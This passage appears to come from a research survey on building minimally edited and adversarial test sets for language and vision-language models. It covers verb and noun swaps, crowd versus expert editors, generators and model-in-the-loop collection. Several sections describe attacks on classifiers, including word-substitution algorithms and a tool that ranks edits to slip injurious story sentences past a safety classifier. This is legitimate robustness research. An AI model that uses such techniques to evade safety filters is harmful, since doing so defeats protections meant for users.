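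Closeness of meaning mattered far more than whether a verb or a noun was swapped. On the program's verb edits for YouTube clips, CLIP4CLIP scored 95.7% when the edited sentence was among the least similar to the original, but only 70.6% when the new verb was an antonym, such as "pushing" for "pulling". People scored 94.1% and 92.9% respectively.

### Does the gap persist?

These scores are old, and the more recent evidence is patchy. On SVO-Probes, the gap between verbs and objects has shrunk in percentage points. *DisCoCLIP* (2025) reports that BLIP, an image-and-text model from 2022, scored 96.4% on objects, 91.9% on subjects and 88.6% on verbs. Its verb score is 7.8 points below its object score, while the difference for the best model of 2021 was 14.6 points, averaging its accuracy on matching and mismatched pairs. However, BLIP made about three times as many mistakes on verbs as on objects,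 and the 2021 model made only 1.7 times as many. The two studies may have scored answers differently.

More training data seems to help models most with verbs. *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions* (2025) found that a model trained on far more data than the other models gained most on the verbs in SVO-Probes. Verbs also had the most room for improvement, which weakens this evidence.

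For *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) edited the picture and the caption together, keeping the rest of the scene in place. Their 1,776 items come from 80 computer-generated scenes and include 101 changes of action and 101 changes of object. To pass an item, a model must match both pictures with both captions. They tested 22 dual encoders, which convert a picture and a caption separately into vectors and compare the two. The best passed 13.9% of items, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. The models failed on most edits to activities and states, and did noticeably better only on a handful of edits to identity and appearance. This is consistent with verb swaps being harder than noun swaps but doesn't establish it, since "identity and appearance" includes colours and patterns as well as objects.

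Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can examine pictures and captions together, passed 42.5% of 200 sampled items, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12.0%. Newer models have overtaken both. The TimeBlind video pairs have no matching noun edits, so models' low scores on them can't show whether actions are harder than objects.

For text, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, made the fairest comparison. They replaced a word wherever it occurred in both the premise and the hypothesis, so that the correct answer stayed the same, and compared verb and noun edits of the same originals. Each original had 20 variants per word class, and the researchers varied the share a model had to get right for the original to count. For ALBERT-XXL, the model with the best average accuracy:

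- On SNLI, nouns were harder than verbs whatever the required share.
- On MultiNLI items from genres not in its training data, verbs were harder throughout.
- On MultiNLI items from familiar genres, verbs were harder only when the required share was high.

Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that verb swaps are generally harder than noun swaps. "Sometimes harder" would be safer, because the results come from one model on 202 to 516 original examples per dataset, and noun swaps were harder on SNLI.

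The gap between verb and noun swaps persisted in an image model tested in 2025, and in text it depends on the dataset. No published study seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on verb and noun edits matched for difficulty.

### Why might verbs be harder?

**Verbs name relations.** You can point at a dog in a photograph, but to recognise chasing you have to find two animals and work out which is chasing the other. Delisle and Perona's colour edits involve no verbs, but they support this explanation. When an edit changed one object's colour, the dual encoders passed between 17% and 52% of items. When it exchanged the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 encoders passed no more than 5.8%. The colour words were equally easy to detect in both cases, but passing the exchanged items also required knowing which colour belonged to which object. The parser's failures may be related,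 since they occurred when a new noun phrase changed which words belonged together.

Pictures may also contain less visual evidence for verbs than for nouns. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Verb Mirage*, added heavy visual noise to photographs and found that models changed their answers about verbs more than their answers about objects in the same photographs. They attributed this to the sparse evidence for verbs. But the size of the visual change can't fully explain why verbs are difficult, because changing an action in CompoSET altered more than a fifth of the pixels, compared with an average of 8% for all edits.

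SVO-Probes also found that, surprisingly, its base model did worse on the verbs that imSitu's annotators had judged visually recognisable than on the rest. Hard verbs included "cut", "break" and "comb", while easy ones included "celebrate" and "attend". Perhaps the model can recognise a celebration from objects such as balloons, but needs to detect what the hands are doing to recognise cutting.

**The new verb may still be partly true.** Someone washing a cup is usually holding it too, so replacing "washing" with "holding" leaves the caption true. Nouns have this problem less often, though it can happen, as with "keyboard" and "laptop". Hendricks and Nematzadeh controlled for it by keeping a pair only if at least two of three workers agreed about which picture the sentence matched. Park and colleagues checked that people could still answer. People scored above 90%, so ambiguous captions don't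 explain most of the models' failures. The risk is greater when the substitute is deliberately close in meaning. The instructions in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) suggest replacing "slicing" with "mincing" and "jogging" with "speed walking", and people could reasonably disagree about whether either change makes the caption false.

**Verbs are rarer and less varied in captions.** Wang and colleagues counted four to ten times as many nouns as verbs in datasets commonly used to train image-and-text models. They also found that models tended to miss rare verbs that were present and detect common ones that were absent. But rarity doesn't explain the gap in SVO-Probes. Hendricks and Nematzadeh grouped the triplets by how often they occurred in the training data, and verbs were the hardest in every group. This grouping controls for the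 frequency of the whole triplet, but not for the variety of scenes in which the verb appeared during training.

A model trained to pick the right caption for a picture from a large batch can usually do so from the nouns alone, because few other captions will mention both a man and a horse. It can therefore do this without learning the difference between riding the horse and leading it. *Rethinking Video-Text Understanding* (2024) attributes video models' poor understanding of actions to shortcuts like this.

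Wang and colleagues tested how much models rely on nouns by replacing the object in their questions, so that "holding a cup" became "holding something". Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by only one to seven points for all seven models they compared, though they call the decline drastic. On yes-or-no questions, three of the seven improved. Text-only models seem to learn nouns and verbs differently. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) found that their knowledge of nouns depends more on which words occur together, and their knowledge of verbs more on sentence structure. A model that makes little use of word order should therefore lose more accuracy on verbs.

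Hendricks and Nematzadeh also checked whether the swapped verbs were closer in meaning than the swapped nouns. The average similarity between word vectors was 0.49 for subjects, 0.29 for verbs and 0.27 for objects. This may help explain why subjects were harder than objects, but not why verbs were hardest. They didn't control for how much the photographs differed. Changing "grass" to "beach" replaces the whole background, while changing "lie" to "sit" may leave it the same, which could explain some of the gap between verbs and objects.

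### What to tell annotators

An instruction to change the verb should cover the whole verb phrase. If "A man is sitting on a bench" becomes "A man is painting a bench", the "on" must be removed too. Park and colleagues' program treated a verb and its preposition as a single unit for this reason, and Glockner and colleagues adjusted articles and prepositions to fit the new word. If the person changes, pronouns may also need to change, as with "her stroller" and "his stroller". None of these adjustments should count as a second edit.

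Replacing a neighbouring noun should count as a swap, and annotators should record it. Iconary's rule of keeping at least one noun, without specifying which, was sensible. *STRIVE* (2026) had language models write sets of sentences of graded plausibility for 60 verbs, varying either who performs the action or what undergoes it. With the better of two methods, only 3% of model-verb pairs earned the top quality grade for both kinds of variation. A verb that allows many different subjects may allow very few objects.

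Some sentences have no good verb swap. *BEiTScore* (2026) tells GPT-4o to output "False" when it can't replace the action and keep the caption fluent, and human annotators should have the same option. When an annotator does swap the verb, someone else should check that the new verb doesn't describe the picture.

Noun swaps go wrong when the rest of the sentence fits only the old noun. *VC-Inspector* (2025) has a model replace an object with another of the same class, such as "dog" for "cat". This prevents the worst nonsense, but changing "bicycle" to "aeroplane" in a caption about a bicycle chained to a lamp post still produces an unlikely scene, so the editor has to read the finished sentence. A model can reject a caption that describes an odd scene without using the picture. Even in SugarCrepe, a dataset whose makers tried to prevent this, *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) found that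 a classifier could identify the false caption from the text alone in 58.2% of object replacements and 61.0% of relation replacements. Odd scenes that are included on purpose belong in a separate test set.

VC-Inspector's rule for verbs is looser than its rule for nouns, since it allows any different action that the subject can perform. The wrong verbs would therefore tend to be further from the originals than the wrong nouns, so comparing verbs with nouns under these rules would probably overstate how well the model handles verbs.

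The replacement should also be about as common as the original, both in general text and in the training captions, because models are biased toward common words. When the wrong character's name was more frequent in training than the right one, CLIP4CLIP's accuracy on film clips was 54.2%, compared with 69.1% overall. Selecting replacements automatically doesn't ensure that they are as common as the originals. Zgreabăn and colleagues accepted only replacements that a language model rated more probable in context than the original word, yet the originals were about three times as common in general text.

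A simple safeguard is to swap each pair of words equally often in both directions, changing "sitting" to "standing" as often as "standing" to "sitting". Each word is then right as often as it is wrong, so preferring the more common word does not raise a model's overall score.

To compare verb swaps with noun swaps, editors should make one of each from the same original sentence. "A woman is sitting on the sofa" could become "A woman is sleeping on the sofa" and "A woman is sitting on the bed". The verb pair and the noun pair should be about equally common and equally close in meaning. Word vectors give a rough measure of closeness but are unreliable for opposites, so pairs such as "push" and "pull" need a separate group.

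## Who should make the edits: experts, crowd workers or software?

An instruction such as "change the verb and keep the rest" gives different results depending on who follows it. Gardner and colleagues want a dataset's creators to edit it, because the creators know which skills it should test and can tell whether an edit stays within its scope. Gardner and colleagues doubt that instructions can easily convey this to crowd workers. They also point out that editing takes a small fraction of the effort of building a dataset, so handing the work to others saves little.

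### The same film reviews, edited twice

One dataset allows a direct comparison of crowd workers and experts. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They asked the workers to reverse the verdict of an IMDb film review, keep the review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Gardner and colleagues later had three experts edit the same 488 test reviews, and both teams tested BERT with the same set-up.

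| Who edited the reviews | BERT on the originals | BERT on the edited reviews | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 93.2 | 88.3 | 4.9 |
| Experts | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 |

The experts' edits lowered the model's score by twice as many points as the crowd workers' edits did, but this difference is uncertain. The gap of 4.1 points between the two edited versions comes to about 20 reviews, which is just within the margin of error for two independent samples of this size. Each team also trained its own copy of BERT. Wrong labels probably don't explain the higher score on the crowd version, since they would normally lower it.

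Accuracy depended far more on the model than on who made the edits. The accuracy of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that here used only which words a review contained, fell from 87.8% to 60.9% on the crowd workers' edits.

Gardner and colleagues describe the two sets of results as very similar and accept that crowd workers may be suitable editors for tasks that are easy to explain. Most people can tell whether a review is favorable, but few know what it means for a prepositional phrase to attach to a verb. The comparison also doesn't quite test the original recommendation, because the experts who edited the IMDb reviews had not created that dataset.

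Crowd workers spent about five minutes on each review, slightly less than the experts, and earned $0.65 per revision. Hiring them reduced the experts' share of the work but didn't remove it, because Kaushik and colleagues still read every revised review themselves over four weeks and rejected about 2%.

Crowd edits can also be very hard for models. Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit the premise or hypothesis of SNLI items so that the correct answer changed to each of the other two in turn. Three different workers checked each new pair, and the researchers settled disagreements and discarded about 9% of the data. BERT, trained on all of SNLI's original training items, scored 90.4% on the original test items, 74.3% on items with an edited hypothesis and 54.3% on items with an edited premise. The 36-point drop on edited premises is larger than any drop in Gardner and colleagues' ten expert-made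 sets.

Some of the labels are debatable, though. In one published example, "A woman is cutting something with scissors" becomes "A woman is reading something about scissors". The new sentence is meant to contradict "A woman uses a tool", but a careful reader could call the pair neutral.

### Many workers, few kinds of edit

Crowd workers are weakest on variety. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted two collections of crowd edits by type, including the SNLI edits from Kaushik and colleagues:

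| Type of edit | SNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a short phrase | 2,760 | 1,866 |
| Replace a few single words | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Only insert words | 1,462 | 536 |
| Only delete words | 562 | 44 |
| Change a number or quantity | 344 | 414 |
| Change a negation | 200 | 683 |

A test set with the SNLI mixture could easily hide a weakness, because a model that failed every negation edit and passed everything else would lose only about three points. Joshi and He suggest that gaps like this can arise when workers rely on simple patterns to reverse an answer. They were mainly concerned with training, where a narrow range of edits does further harm.

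Hiring more workers makes the edits only somewhat more varied. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each film review, then divided the number of positions that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. This overlap averaged 25.5%, ranging from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. A second worker therefore usually changes different words, but may change them in the same way, for instance by swapping one adjective for another.

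Better instructions are a more direct remedy. The experts who made the 2020 contrast sets worked from lists of phenomena, and CondaQA's crowd workers had to make three specified kinds of edit to each passage.

In-house annotators fall between experts and crowd workers. A research team can train them and answer their questions, but they may not know the task as well as its designers. For Iconary, a prepared word list and a recommender partly compensated for this by limiting the available replacements in advance. This is enough for swapping nouns, but it would be little help in finding the one phrase that reverses the answer to a question.

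### People against search algorithms

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had both people and software replace single words in film reviews. The edits had to make a classifier misjudge the review without changing the opinion a reader would see in it.

After three practice tasks, 43 crowd workers edited four IMDb reviews each. They could replace words but not add or delete any. After every change, the screen showed them the classifier's new prediction and highlighted the words that most affected that prediction. The classifier, a version of RoBERTa, was right on 93.8% of unedited reviews. Four search algorithms then edited the same 170 reviews, and a separate group rated every text from 1 to 5 for sentiment and naturalness.

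| Editor | Changed the classifier's answer | Successful edits that kept the sentiment | Loss of naturalness | Queries to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

The last two columns are averages for edits that changed the classifier's answer and kept the sentiment. The negative figure means raters found those reviews slightly more natural after editing.

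Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough rate of usable edits, about 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler. In the other 42% of the people's successful edits, the raters no longer agreed with the original label. The classifier may well have been right to change its answer in those cases, because the review now expressed a different opinion. Without the second group of raters, these edits would have counted as classifier errors.

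People's one clear advantage was that they needed only 11 queries on average. The naturalness scores of their successful edits didn't differ significantly from those of any algorithm. People introduced new grammatical errors in 34.7% of reviews, compared with 22.4% for SememePSO and 92.4% for BAE. Researchers in language processing who tried the task changed the classifier's answer less often than the crowd workers had.

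However, the figures for preserved sentiment overstate how well the algorithms preserve meaning. In a review complaining about "one of the dullest movies" the writer had seen, TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest". Raters still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so hostile. In a one-sentence item, the same edit would probably have changed the correct answer.

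### Can software work out a new answer?

An algorithm like TextFooler can work by trial and error because its edits are supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged. Edits that change the correct answer are harder to automate. Gardner and colleagues argue that automating them usually "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task". They advise people to spend their time on these edits and leave the easier ones to software.

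Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) automated an easier kind of edit in *It's Morphin' Time!* Their program, Morpheus, changes only the grammatical forms of nouns, verbs and adjectives, which rarely changes the correct answer. It turned "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" into "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" BERT had answered "2018" to the original question but found no answer to the edited one. On answerable questions, choosing the forms at random lowered the score of one version of BERT from 81.2 to 74.1. Choosing the forms that the model handled worst lowered it to 57.5.

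Software can also make answer-changing edits if it has information that the tested model lacks. Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, used GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Each photograph comes with a scene graph, which lists the objects in it, their properties and their positions relative to one another. The program makes an edit in four steps:

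1. It matches "Is there a fence near the puddle?" to the pattern "Is there X near the Y?". The recorded answer is "yes".
2. It picks another object to replace the fence, such as a wall.
3. It checks that the scene graph contains no wall.
4. It writes "Is there a wall near the puddle?" and records the answer "no".

The program does not need to interpret the image. With six question patterns, it covered about 29,000 questions, or 22% of GQA's validation set. The accuracy of LXMERT, which did have to process the images, fell from 83.9% to 67.2%. When the program swapped "left" and "right" or changed a similar relation, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 93% to 55%, barely better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

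People answered 76.6% of a sample of the original questions correctly and 72.3% of the edited versions. Bitton and colleagues attribute most of that small drop to errors in the scene graphs. The program relies on these human descriptions of the pictures, so if nobody recorded a wall that is visible in the photograph, its "no" is wrong.

Ordinary text has no scene graph, so *Break, Perturb, Build* (Geva, Wolfson and Berant, 2021) uses a model to create a substitute from the question. One original question is "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?" The model divides it into three steps: find one gallery's founding date, find the other's, and choose the earlier one. A rule then replaces the last step with a subtraction, and a second model turns the new steps into a question about how many years apart the galleries were founded.

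The program uses logic to find the new answer where it can. If two people are both opera composers, the answer to "Is neither of them an opera composer?" must be "no". Otherwise, a reading-comprehension model answers the individual steps and the program combines the results. This partly meets Gardner and colleagues' objection, because a step such as looking up two dates is easier than answering the whole question. Sometimes the program can't find the answer but can still rule some answers out. For example, if it changes a sum of two positive numbers to a difference, the new answer can't be larger than the old one.

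The method produced more than 61,000 edited items from DROP. Crowd workers judged 85% of a sample of those items valid, compared with 89% for HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions combine facts from several passages. The reading model supplied 5.8% of the new answers for DROP but 61.8% for HotpotQA, so it probably wasn't the main source of invalid items. More of the errors may have come from dividing and rewriting the questions.

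Even so, an error rate of 10% to 15% is too high for an unchecked test set. Those errors could lower a perfect model's score by 10 to 15 points, and the smallest drop Geva and colleagues report for the models they tested is 13 points.

### Generators that edit on request

Rules can make only the changes that somebody has programmed. Controlled generators are more flexible because they are language models trained to edit a sentence in a way the user specifies. Polyjuice (2021) is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and edited sentences. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) used eight of its edit types, including negation, changes of quantity, insertion, deletion and reordering. A user can also replace part of the sentence with a blank to show where the edit should go. If the user blanks out "washing" in "A boy is washing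 a dog", Polyjuice might write "brushing".

Tailor, a later generator, gives more control over who does what to whom. Its user can specify that the dog now chases the boy, or change the verb's tense or voice.

Neither generator removes the need for people. Polyjuice has to learn from existing pairs of edited texts, which many tasks lack, as *TIGTEC* (2023) points out. Its output also needs sorting. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), researchers generated 16 candidates from each sentence, deleted leftover placeholder words from some of them, and passed only the best to human raters. Above all, generators of this kind return a sentence without the correct answer, so someone still has to label it.

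Generators can add variety by making larger changes. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that small edits tend to be simplistic, whether people or programs make them. Their method rewrites film reviews more freely and was designed to produce training data, where naturalness and variety are clear advantages. In a test set, larger edits make failures harder to explain.

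### A language model as editor

General-purpose language models can follow written instructions much as a human editor does, without training on edited pairs. For *FLUKE*, GPT-4o made 17 kinds of edit to items from six existing tests. These included misspellings, capital letters, passive verbs, synonyms, negation, casual style and Singaporean English. Three others were meant to reveal bias by adding old-fashioned words, using names from under-represented regions or changing the text's length.

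A program first discarded any of GPT-4o's edits that changed more characters than expected. For four of the six tests, annotators then compared each original with its edited version and judged whether the edit made the requested change and was fluent. Four people judged each item, and the researchers kept only items that a majority of reliable annotators approved. In a second stage, annotators chose the correct answer to the edited item without seeing the original answer. The researchers again took the majority view and removed items that annotators found impossible to decide.

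The first stage gives a direct measure of how often a language model makes the edit it was asked for:

| Edit by GPT-4o | Share that people accepted |
|---|---|
| Rewrite in casual style | 93% |
| Rewrite in Singaporean English | 86% |
| Add a word with a conjunction | 84% |
| Change an active verb to a passive one | 76% |
| Replace a word with a synonym or related term | 75% |
| Add a negation | 73% |
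| Change a word or phrase that links ideas | 63% |
| Use a compound word | 61% |
| Swap two people or things in a sentence | 59% |
| Change how a word is formed | 50% |

The published rates for 14 kinds of edit average 74%. GPT-4o did well on free rewriting but worse on the narrow grammatical changes that minimal edits most often require. The lowest rate may partly reflect confusing instructions. *FLUKE* describes that edit as replacing a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix, but its sample instructions for annotators describe the reverse.

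Results from the second stage show that the new answer can't be reliably inferred from the type of edit. Adding a negation changed the correct answer in 53% of sentiment items, 49% of items about what a pronoun refers to and 41% of items about contradictions in dialogue. A program that reversed the answer after every negation would have mislabelled about half of these items.

GPT-4o wrote the drafts quickly, but checking them was expensive. The annotators cost €7,233 at €12 an hour. The four tests have about 6,800 edited items in total, so checking cost just over €1 per item. If all the money went on wages, checking took more than five minutes of paid time per item, longer than experts needed to write an edit for most of the 2020 contrast sets. Several people judged each item, so the labels are more trustworthy than one person's, but the comparison undermines the idea that a language model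 makes edited test sets almost free. For the other two tests, the researchers used only the more reliable kinds of edit and checked the results themselves.

*FLUKE* scores a model by how often an edit changes whether its answer is correct. Of all the edits, negation had the largest effect on school mathematics problems and on following instructions. GPT-5's correctness changed on 7% of negated mathematics problems, compared with an average of 1.6% across all edits, and on 23% of negated instructions, compared with 8.8%. Reasoning models were not always more stable. GPT-5 was the most stable model on pronouns, but on finding names in text its correctness changed more often than that of Llama 3.1, an older model without explicit reasoning. Each figure for a single kind of edit is based on about 100 items, so small differences between models mean little.

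GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so it might have done better on its own edits. *FLUKE* reports no clear relation between how well GPT-4o wrote a kind of edit and how well it performed on that kind. That is mildly reassuring, but having another model edit the same originals would be a better test, because it would show whether each model does best on its own wording.

The Gemini-written SNLI edits, *STRIVE* and *FLUKE* involved different tasks and quality checks, so their results can't be combined into a single error rate for language models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably have fewer drafts rejected.

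### Have language models met the objection?

Language models have largely removed the need for human editors on older and easier datasets. A current model can probably label most edits of a film review correctly, and a contrast set made with such a model could be useful for testing a smaller or cheaper one.

The objection applies again when the model under test is as capable as the editor. Suppose the editor misunderstands "unless" and labels items accordingly. A model that understands the word will lose marks on those items, while one that shares the misunderstanding will gain them. Having several models vote on the label won't help if they share the misunderstanding too. Keeping only the items on which they agree won't help either, because it removes the hardest ones.

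Bitton and colleagues' approach doesn't have this problem, because the program finds the answer in a record that the tested model has no access to. A language model could write more natural questions from the same record while the program still supplied the answers. The approach works however capable the tested model is, but only for tasks with a reliable record, such as a scene graph, a table of figures or a set of formal rules.

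### Dividing the work

The evidence favours letting software draft the edits and people decide which ones to use:

1. **People choose the changes.** The dataset's creators list the phenomena to test, write a few examples of each and set a quota for each type, so that negation doesn't end up as 3% of the set.
2. **Software writes the drafts.** It uses rules where a record supplies the answer and a language model elsewhere. At *FLUKE*'s average acceptance rate, 500 usable edits would take about 670 drafts.
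3. **Software removes obvious failures,** such as duplicates, leftover placeholders and drafts that change too much of the text.
4. **People compare each remaining draft with its original.** They check that the requested change is there and that nothing else has changed the meaning.
5. **Other people answer the edited items.** They shouldn't see the original answer or the one the editor intended, and they need the option of saying that an item has no clear answer. At least three people should answer each item, so that a majority can settle it.
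6. **Experts write what the software can't.** For edits like those to the parsing sentences, a poor draft saves little time.

If a program computed the answers from a reliable record, or if the edits change only spelling or word endings, the team can relax the fifth step and check a random sample to estimate the error rate. If 10 of 200 sampled items contain errors, the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. The team can then decide whether that is small enough compared with the drop in scores it hopes to measure.

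## Should annotators see a model's answers while they edit?

Software can also help during the editing itself, by showing the editor how a model answers each version of an item. The editor can then keep changing the item until the model gets it wrong. Researchers call this having a *model in the loop*, and it usually works like this:

1. A person writes an item or edits an existing one, and gives the correct answer.
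2. The model answers at once, often with a probability for each possible answer.
3. If the model is right, the person tries again, up to some limit.
4. If the model is wrong, other people check the item, and the organisers keep it only if the checkers confirm the person's answer.

Without the fourth step, an annotator could "fool" a model by marking a wrong answer as correct. Contrast set editors deliberately work without a model.

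### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the procedure to natural language inference. Crowd workers received a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and wrote a new hypothesis to match instead of editing an existing one. They had five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. One news passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

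Nie and colleagues used BERT in the first round. For the second, they switched to RoBERTa, a similar but stronger model, and added the first round's items to its training data. They trained several copies and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the weaknesses of a single copy. For the third round, they retrained RoBERTa on the second round's items too. They also added passages from news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides to the Wikipedia passages they had used before.

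| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, retrained |
| Hypotheses the model seemed to get wrong | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Errors that checkers confirmed | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average attempts | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average minutes per confirmed error | 3.3 | 5.9 | 4.7 |

RoBERTa was harder to fool than BERT. The slight rise in errors in the third round comes from the new kinds of passage, since the confirmed error rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.9%. In the last two rounds, checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. Without this check, the other half would have counted as model failures even though their answers were doubtful.

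The test sets contain only confirmed errors, so BERT scores 0% on the first round's test. The RoBERTa copies score 19.3% and 20.4% on the second and third rounds' tests, where guessing would give 33%. These scores don't measure how often BERT or RoBERTa gets inference items wrong in general.

### Three linguists on Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website of the same name where people can try to fool models at inference, reading comprehension, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. The site shows the model's probabilities and can highlight the words that most influenced its answer.

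Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their experience as annotators in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. All three have postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. They wrote 100 questions about short passages, 49 individually and 51 in groups of two or three. The answer to each question had to be a phrase from the passage.

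Dynabench credited them with fooling the model on 47 questions and counted the other 53 as successes for the model. By their own judgement, they had made a mistake when marking the correct answer to two of the 47, and the model had failed on ten of the 53. By this count, the model failed on 55 questions. Nobody else had checked these judgements at that stage.

Most of the ten came from the scoring rule. Dynabench scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one, calculated as 2 × (shared words) / (words in both answers combined), and accepted any answer that scored above 0.4. One question asked when a walkway was open to pedestrians only. The correct answer was "5:00 am to 6:00 pm, or 9:00 pm during DST", and the model answered "5:00 am to 3:30 pm". The two answers share four words and have 15 in total, so the model's answer scored 8/15, or 0.53, and was accepted despite giving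 the wrong end time.

Working together barely reduced the time needed for each credited success. A person alone took about 26 minutes, pairs took 23 minutes of elapsed time, and groups of three took 25. Combined working time per success was therefore much higher for groups, at 46 minutes for pairs and 74 for groups of three. Groups of three had only five successes, too few to be sure of the result.

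Practice seems to have helped more. When the annotators worked alone, the share of questions the model got wrong rose from zero in the first session to 61% in the last. For instance, they noticed that the model tended to give short answers, so they began asking for things like the "full location" of a story. They also thought many of their successful questions were unnatural.

### A tool that suggests changes

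Iconary's recommender suggested replacement words that were related in meaning to the original phrase. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a tool that instead ranked its suggestions by their effect on a classifier. The classifier read a short story excerpt with a proposed next sentence, and had to block the sentence if it introduced an injury to a character. Contractors edited these snippets, trying to make the classifier pass one that a reader would still recognise as injurious.

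The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, a list of plausible replacements and insertions from a language model appeared, with those that lowered the score most at the top. Contractors could also type in changes of their own. Ziegler and colleagues then trained the classifier on the successful edits and had contractors attack it again. These are the average times to find one error:

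| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on attacks | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After training on attacks | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool cut the time needed by more than a third in both cases. The training roughly doubled the time, with or without the tool. The 44-minute figure is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 31 to 67 minutes.

However, the longer times partly depend on who was searching. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the better-trained classifiers. The researchers used the same tool with different tactics and found more blatant failures.

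### Is the resulting test fair?

A list of words sorted by their effect on one classifier steers annotators toward that classifier's weak points, which other classifiers may not share. Even without such a list, keeping only the items that one model fails makes a test unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 edits wrong, and 50 of those errors are on the same edits. If the team keeps only the 100 edits that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they were equally accurate on the full set. If the team instead keeps the 100 that B got wrong, the scores are reversed.

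Adversarial NLI has this problem. After training that included the first round's items, RoBERTa scored about 91% on MultiNLI and BERT about 86%. On the second round's test, BERT scored 32.6%, no better than guessing, and RoBERTa scored 19.3%. The items were hard for both models, but selection had pushed the stronger model's score well below the weaker one's.

For *DynaSent*, a sentiment dataset, Potts, Geiger and colleagues (2020), in *DynaSent*, used two versions of a RoBERTa classifier in turn. They chose each test set so that the version in use would do no better than chance:

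| Classifier | Test chosen against the first version | Test chosen against the second version |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 33.3 | 56.8 |
| Second version | 81.4 | 33.3 |

Each version scores very poorly on its own test and much better on the other's. The second version had trained on other items from the first round, which partly explains its score of 81.4 on the first test. That training doesn't explain the gap on the second test, where the older version scored more than 23 points higher.

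In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined the effect of selection on a larger scale, without human writers. They used a program called AFLite to delete easy items from existing tests. AFLite takes a model's internal representation of each item and trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data. It then deletes the test items that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process until little is left to delete. Phang and colleagues ran it with 18 models on two inference datasets and two commonsense datasets, and scored all 18 models on every filtered test.

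Stronger filtering models produced tests that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of models also changed with the choice of filter. Models generally fell several places in the ranking when the test was filtered with their own pretrained version, and none rose. The weakest models did not fall because they had no room to do so.

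Some of the reshuffling is unsurprising, because all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on the inference tests with the strongest filters, so a few items could change the order. But no model moved up on its own filtered test, whereas chance alone would sometimes have moved one up.

The filtering also favoured items that people disagreed about. Five crowd workers had labelled each inference item, and the stronger the filtering model, the less they had agreed on the items that remained. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If many were ambiguous or mislabelled, comparisons between models would depend on the items with the least reliable answers.

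These results come from deleting items rather than having people write them, so they apply only partly to edited tests. Phang and colleagues also checked Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, a reading dataset that people wrote with a model in the loop. They found similar signs of unfairness, but only two of their 18 models had been targets, and they drew no strong conclusion.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, treat Dynabench as another method that selects examples because a model gets them wrong. They agree with the criticisms of ordinary tests but want to repair those tests directly, for example by having experts work with crowd workers and checking more of the labels.

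### How seeing the answers changes what people write

Besides the effect of selection, people may write different items when they can see a model's answers. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions with BERT in the loop, with a second model, ELECTRA, in the loop, or with no model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions per passage and received the same basic pay. Workers with a model could double their pay by fooling it every time. The study involved 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions, and cost about $50,000.

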